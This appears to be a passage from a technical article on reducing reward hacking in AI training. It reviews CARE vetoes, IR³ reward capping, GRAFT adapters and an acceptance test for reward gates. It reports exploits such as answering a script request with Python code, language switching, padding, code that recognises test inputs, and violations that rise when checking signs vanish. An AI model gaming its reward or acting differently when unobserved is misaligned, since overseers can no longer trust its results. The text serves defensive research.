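The difference appeared when Anwar and colleagues moved the learned constraints to other agents. They took the constraints from a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to avoid a forbidden region, and gave them to the same robot with two disabled legs and to a simple robot with a different reward. Only the constraints from their own method let the new agents match an expert. Agents given the imitation method's constraints broke no rules but earned less than agents that ignored the rules, so those constraints must have forbidden too much.

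The second training step also limits what the method can find. The network learns to forbid something only if the agent tries it and the expert doesn't. If the agent first discovers an exploit after the constraints are final, they may not forbid it.

The demonstrations also need to leave out actions that should be forbidden and include valid actions that the agent is likely to take. If the coding agent's experts sometimes edit test files for legitimate reasons, the network has little basis for forbidding such edits. If the experts never use a valid debugging tool that the agent relies on, the network may forbid the tool. The method also judges each action from the current state alone, so it can't learn "run the tests before submitting" unless the state records whether the agent has run them. The derivation assumes that actions have predictable results, and it covers only rules that allow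 no violations.

### Adding a veto when an exploit appears

*CARE*, from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Meituan, needs one good answer to each prompt instead of an expert's full behavior. GPT-4.1 writes this *reference answer* in advance from the prompt and its rubric. The researchers kept only answers that two other models both accepted. People then checked 200 of those and approved 199.

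During training, a judging model compares the highest-scoring rollout for each prompt with the reference answer. It checks for exploits only in the criteria that the rollout met, since an agent gains nothing from a criterion it failed. If the rollout exploited one of them, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a veto. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality between the rollout and the reference answer into an ordinary criterion.

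A response earns the share of the criteria that it meets, or nothing if it fails a veto.

One user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required the response to be "a script". The model returned Python code. The reference answer was a commentary, which made the mistake obvious, and the judge added a veto against programming scripts. In another case, the model answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic and Chinese, and the judge added a veto against switching languages.

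The researchers tested parts of the method separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Arena-Hard tests models on difficult user requests, and InfoBench measures the percentage of instructions a model follows.

| Training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Fixed rubric with two general criteria against exploits | 2.4 | 82.0 |
| Exploit repairs, with vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Exploit repairs, new criteria only averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 |
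| Exploit repairs, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| New quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Exploit repairs and new quality criteria | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Treating criteria as vetoes did better than averaging them on each test, which is direct evidence for making such criteria non-negotiable. But the differences are only about 2 points, and only the full method has reported repeat runs. Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from the new quality criteria, not from blocking exploits.

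Removing the reference answer lowered InfoBench scores more than having no repairs at all. An audit suggests this happened because the judge raised more false alarms, each of which takes the whole reward away from good work. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's exploit detections when it had the reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. The audit did not measure how many exploits the judge missed.

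The method makes each training step take 41% longer. It also needs tasks for which somebody can write a trustworthy answer in advance, and it compares only final responses. For the coding agent, a reference repair would help expose code that recognises the test inputs, but it would help less if the agent copied a correct repair from the internet.

### Capping the exploitative part of a reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. It assumes no access to that reward, only to the model before and after training on human preferences.

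First, they reconstruct the reward. A new network sees one response from the trained model among several from the original and learns to pick it out, by giving a higher score to whatever training made more common. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed scores and the real ones was 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its own results make it the maximum.)

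Next, a sparse autoencoder splits each score into contributions from many features. Beigi and colleagues then supply about 100 to 500 examples of known exploits. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the flagged features included padding, repetition and needless caveats.

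This divides the reward into a clean part and an exploitative part. Beigi and colleagues retrain the model to maximise the clean part while capping the exploitative one:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{clean}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{hack}}] \le \epsilon$$

The cap $\epsilon$ is usually 10% to 20% of the original average, and an adaptive multiplier enforces it. The table compares the cap with simpler options. Its first two result columns come from an experiment with a known true reward, and the last comes from a model that had become too cautious.

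| Retraining | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Clean part minus a fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Clean part with a cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The model with the cap still refused 90.9% of harmful requests, compared with 89.8% for the model trained on the proxy. The cap did slightly worse than the fixed penalty in every column, but it doesn't require the designer to tune the penalty by hand.

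Beigi and colleagues call the cap a hard constraint, but it limits only an average, so clean responses can offset exploitative ones. The cap also applies to an estimate. If the model finds an exploit that works through features nobody flagged, the gain counts as clean reward and training encourages it. The method also needs examples of exploits, so it is more useful for removing a known exploit than for finding a new one.

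### Whether repair converges or only moves the exploit

The designer can stop adding constraints once no exploit the agent could find earns more reward than doing the task as intended, but it is hard to know when this is true. A period without new exploits may only mean that the agent hasn't found the next one yet.

The *CARE* training runs show how long such a period can last. The researchers measured the model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answers to the reference answers. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked at about step 100 and then fell. With two general criteria against exploits, it began to fall only after about step 220. It stayed fairly level with exploit repairs alone, and with the full method it was still rising when training ended at step 300. In three repeat runs of the full method, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300.

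This is good evidence that continuing repair works better than a fixed list of rules, but weaker evidence of convergence. Each rubric applies to a single prompt, so a veto added for one prompt leaves the same loophole open in others. One pass through the prompts takes about 94 steps, so in 300 steps the agent trained on most prompts only three times, and only about twice with a revised rubric.

A designer can estimate how much reviewers are still missing by counting the kinds of exploit they have seen only once. Suppose reviewers sort 200 exploiting rollouts by kind, and six are the only example of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for unseen categories, about 6/200, or 3%, of the agent's exploiting rollouts are of a kind the reviewers haven't seen. If this share falls from 12% to 5% to 1% over three rounds of repair and retraining, the repairs are probably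 catching up. If it stays near 12%, the agent is finding new exploits as fast as the designer closes old ones. The estimate covers only exploits that reviewers can recognise, and only the current version of the agent.

Another approach drops the penalty. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), an October post on Anthropic's alignment blog, presents a method called GRAFT, which attaches an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the model. When a monitor flags a rollout as an exploit, only the adapter learns from it, and the researchers remove the adapter after training.

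Hu and colleagues found that GRAFT can prevent exploits, including ones the monitor can't detect, while the model still learns the intended task. This is plausibly because once the adapter supplies the cheating, the rest of the model gains little by learning to cheat too. If the result holds more widely, a monitor could be useful even if it caught only some exploits, whereas with a gate, every missed exploit still earns reward. So far, they have tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

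### An acceptance test

Before relying on a gate, the designer should be able to show each of the following for the agent, tasks and checker they will use.

| What to show | Result that rejects the gate |
|---|---|
| The hidden measurement rises with the reward over the full length of training, in several runs | The reward rises while the hidden measurement falls by more than chance explains |
| Training without the gate, from the same checkpoint, does worse on the hidden measurement | The gate makes no difference beyond the variation between runs |
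| Deliberate cheats earn less on average than honest work, even on the hardest tasks | The false-pass rate could plausibly be above the break-even rate |
| Unusual honest solutions pass, and an idle agent earns nothing | Idling pays as well as honest work |
| The agent reports failure on tasks that have no permitted solution | The agent earns the reward for success on any of them |
| Violations are equally rare when the agent has no sign that anyone is checking | Violations rise when signs of checking disappear |
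| Reviewers find a loophole that a colleague planted | The agent learns to use the loophole and the reviewers miss it |

The third row needs the break-even formula from the earlier calculation of false passes. If a caught cheat earns −0.1 and the agent solves the hardest tasks honestly 1% of the time, cheating earns more on average than honest work once more than 10% of cheats pass the gate. If the designer tests 30 varied cheats and none pass, the true false-pass rate is probably no higher than 9.5%, just under the break-even rate. If a caught cheat earns 0 instead, the break-even rate falls to 1%, and the designer needs to test about 300 cheats with no false pass.

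Tasks with no permitted solution are especially useful because any success must be an exploit or a checker error, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. One such task, which Anthropic has added to its pre-release tests, is a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the agent can't solve within its permitted scope.

The planted loophole tests the reviewers as well as the gate. *Steering RL Training*, which compares remedies for reward hacking, recommends studying exploits that a model learns during training and almost never uses beforehand. The prompt shouldn't hint at the loophole, because a model that follows a hint may have misread its instructions. The designer should plant the loophole in a separate training run and discard the resulting model.

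A gate that has passed testing needs retesting whenever the agent, the tasks or the checker changes. Anthropic says its pre-release audit did not reveal the severe misalignment behind the incidents it assessed, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.
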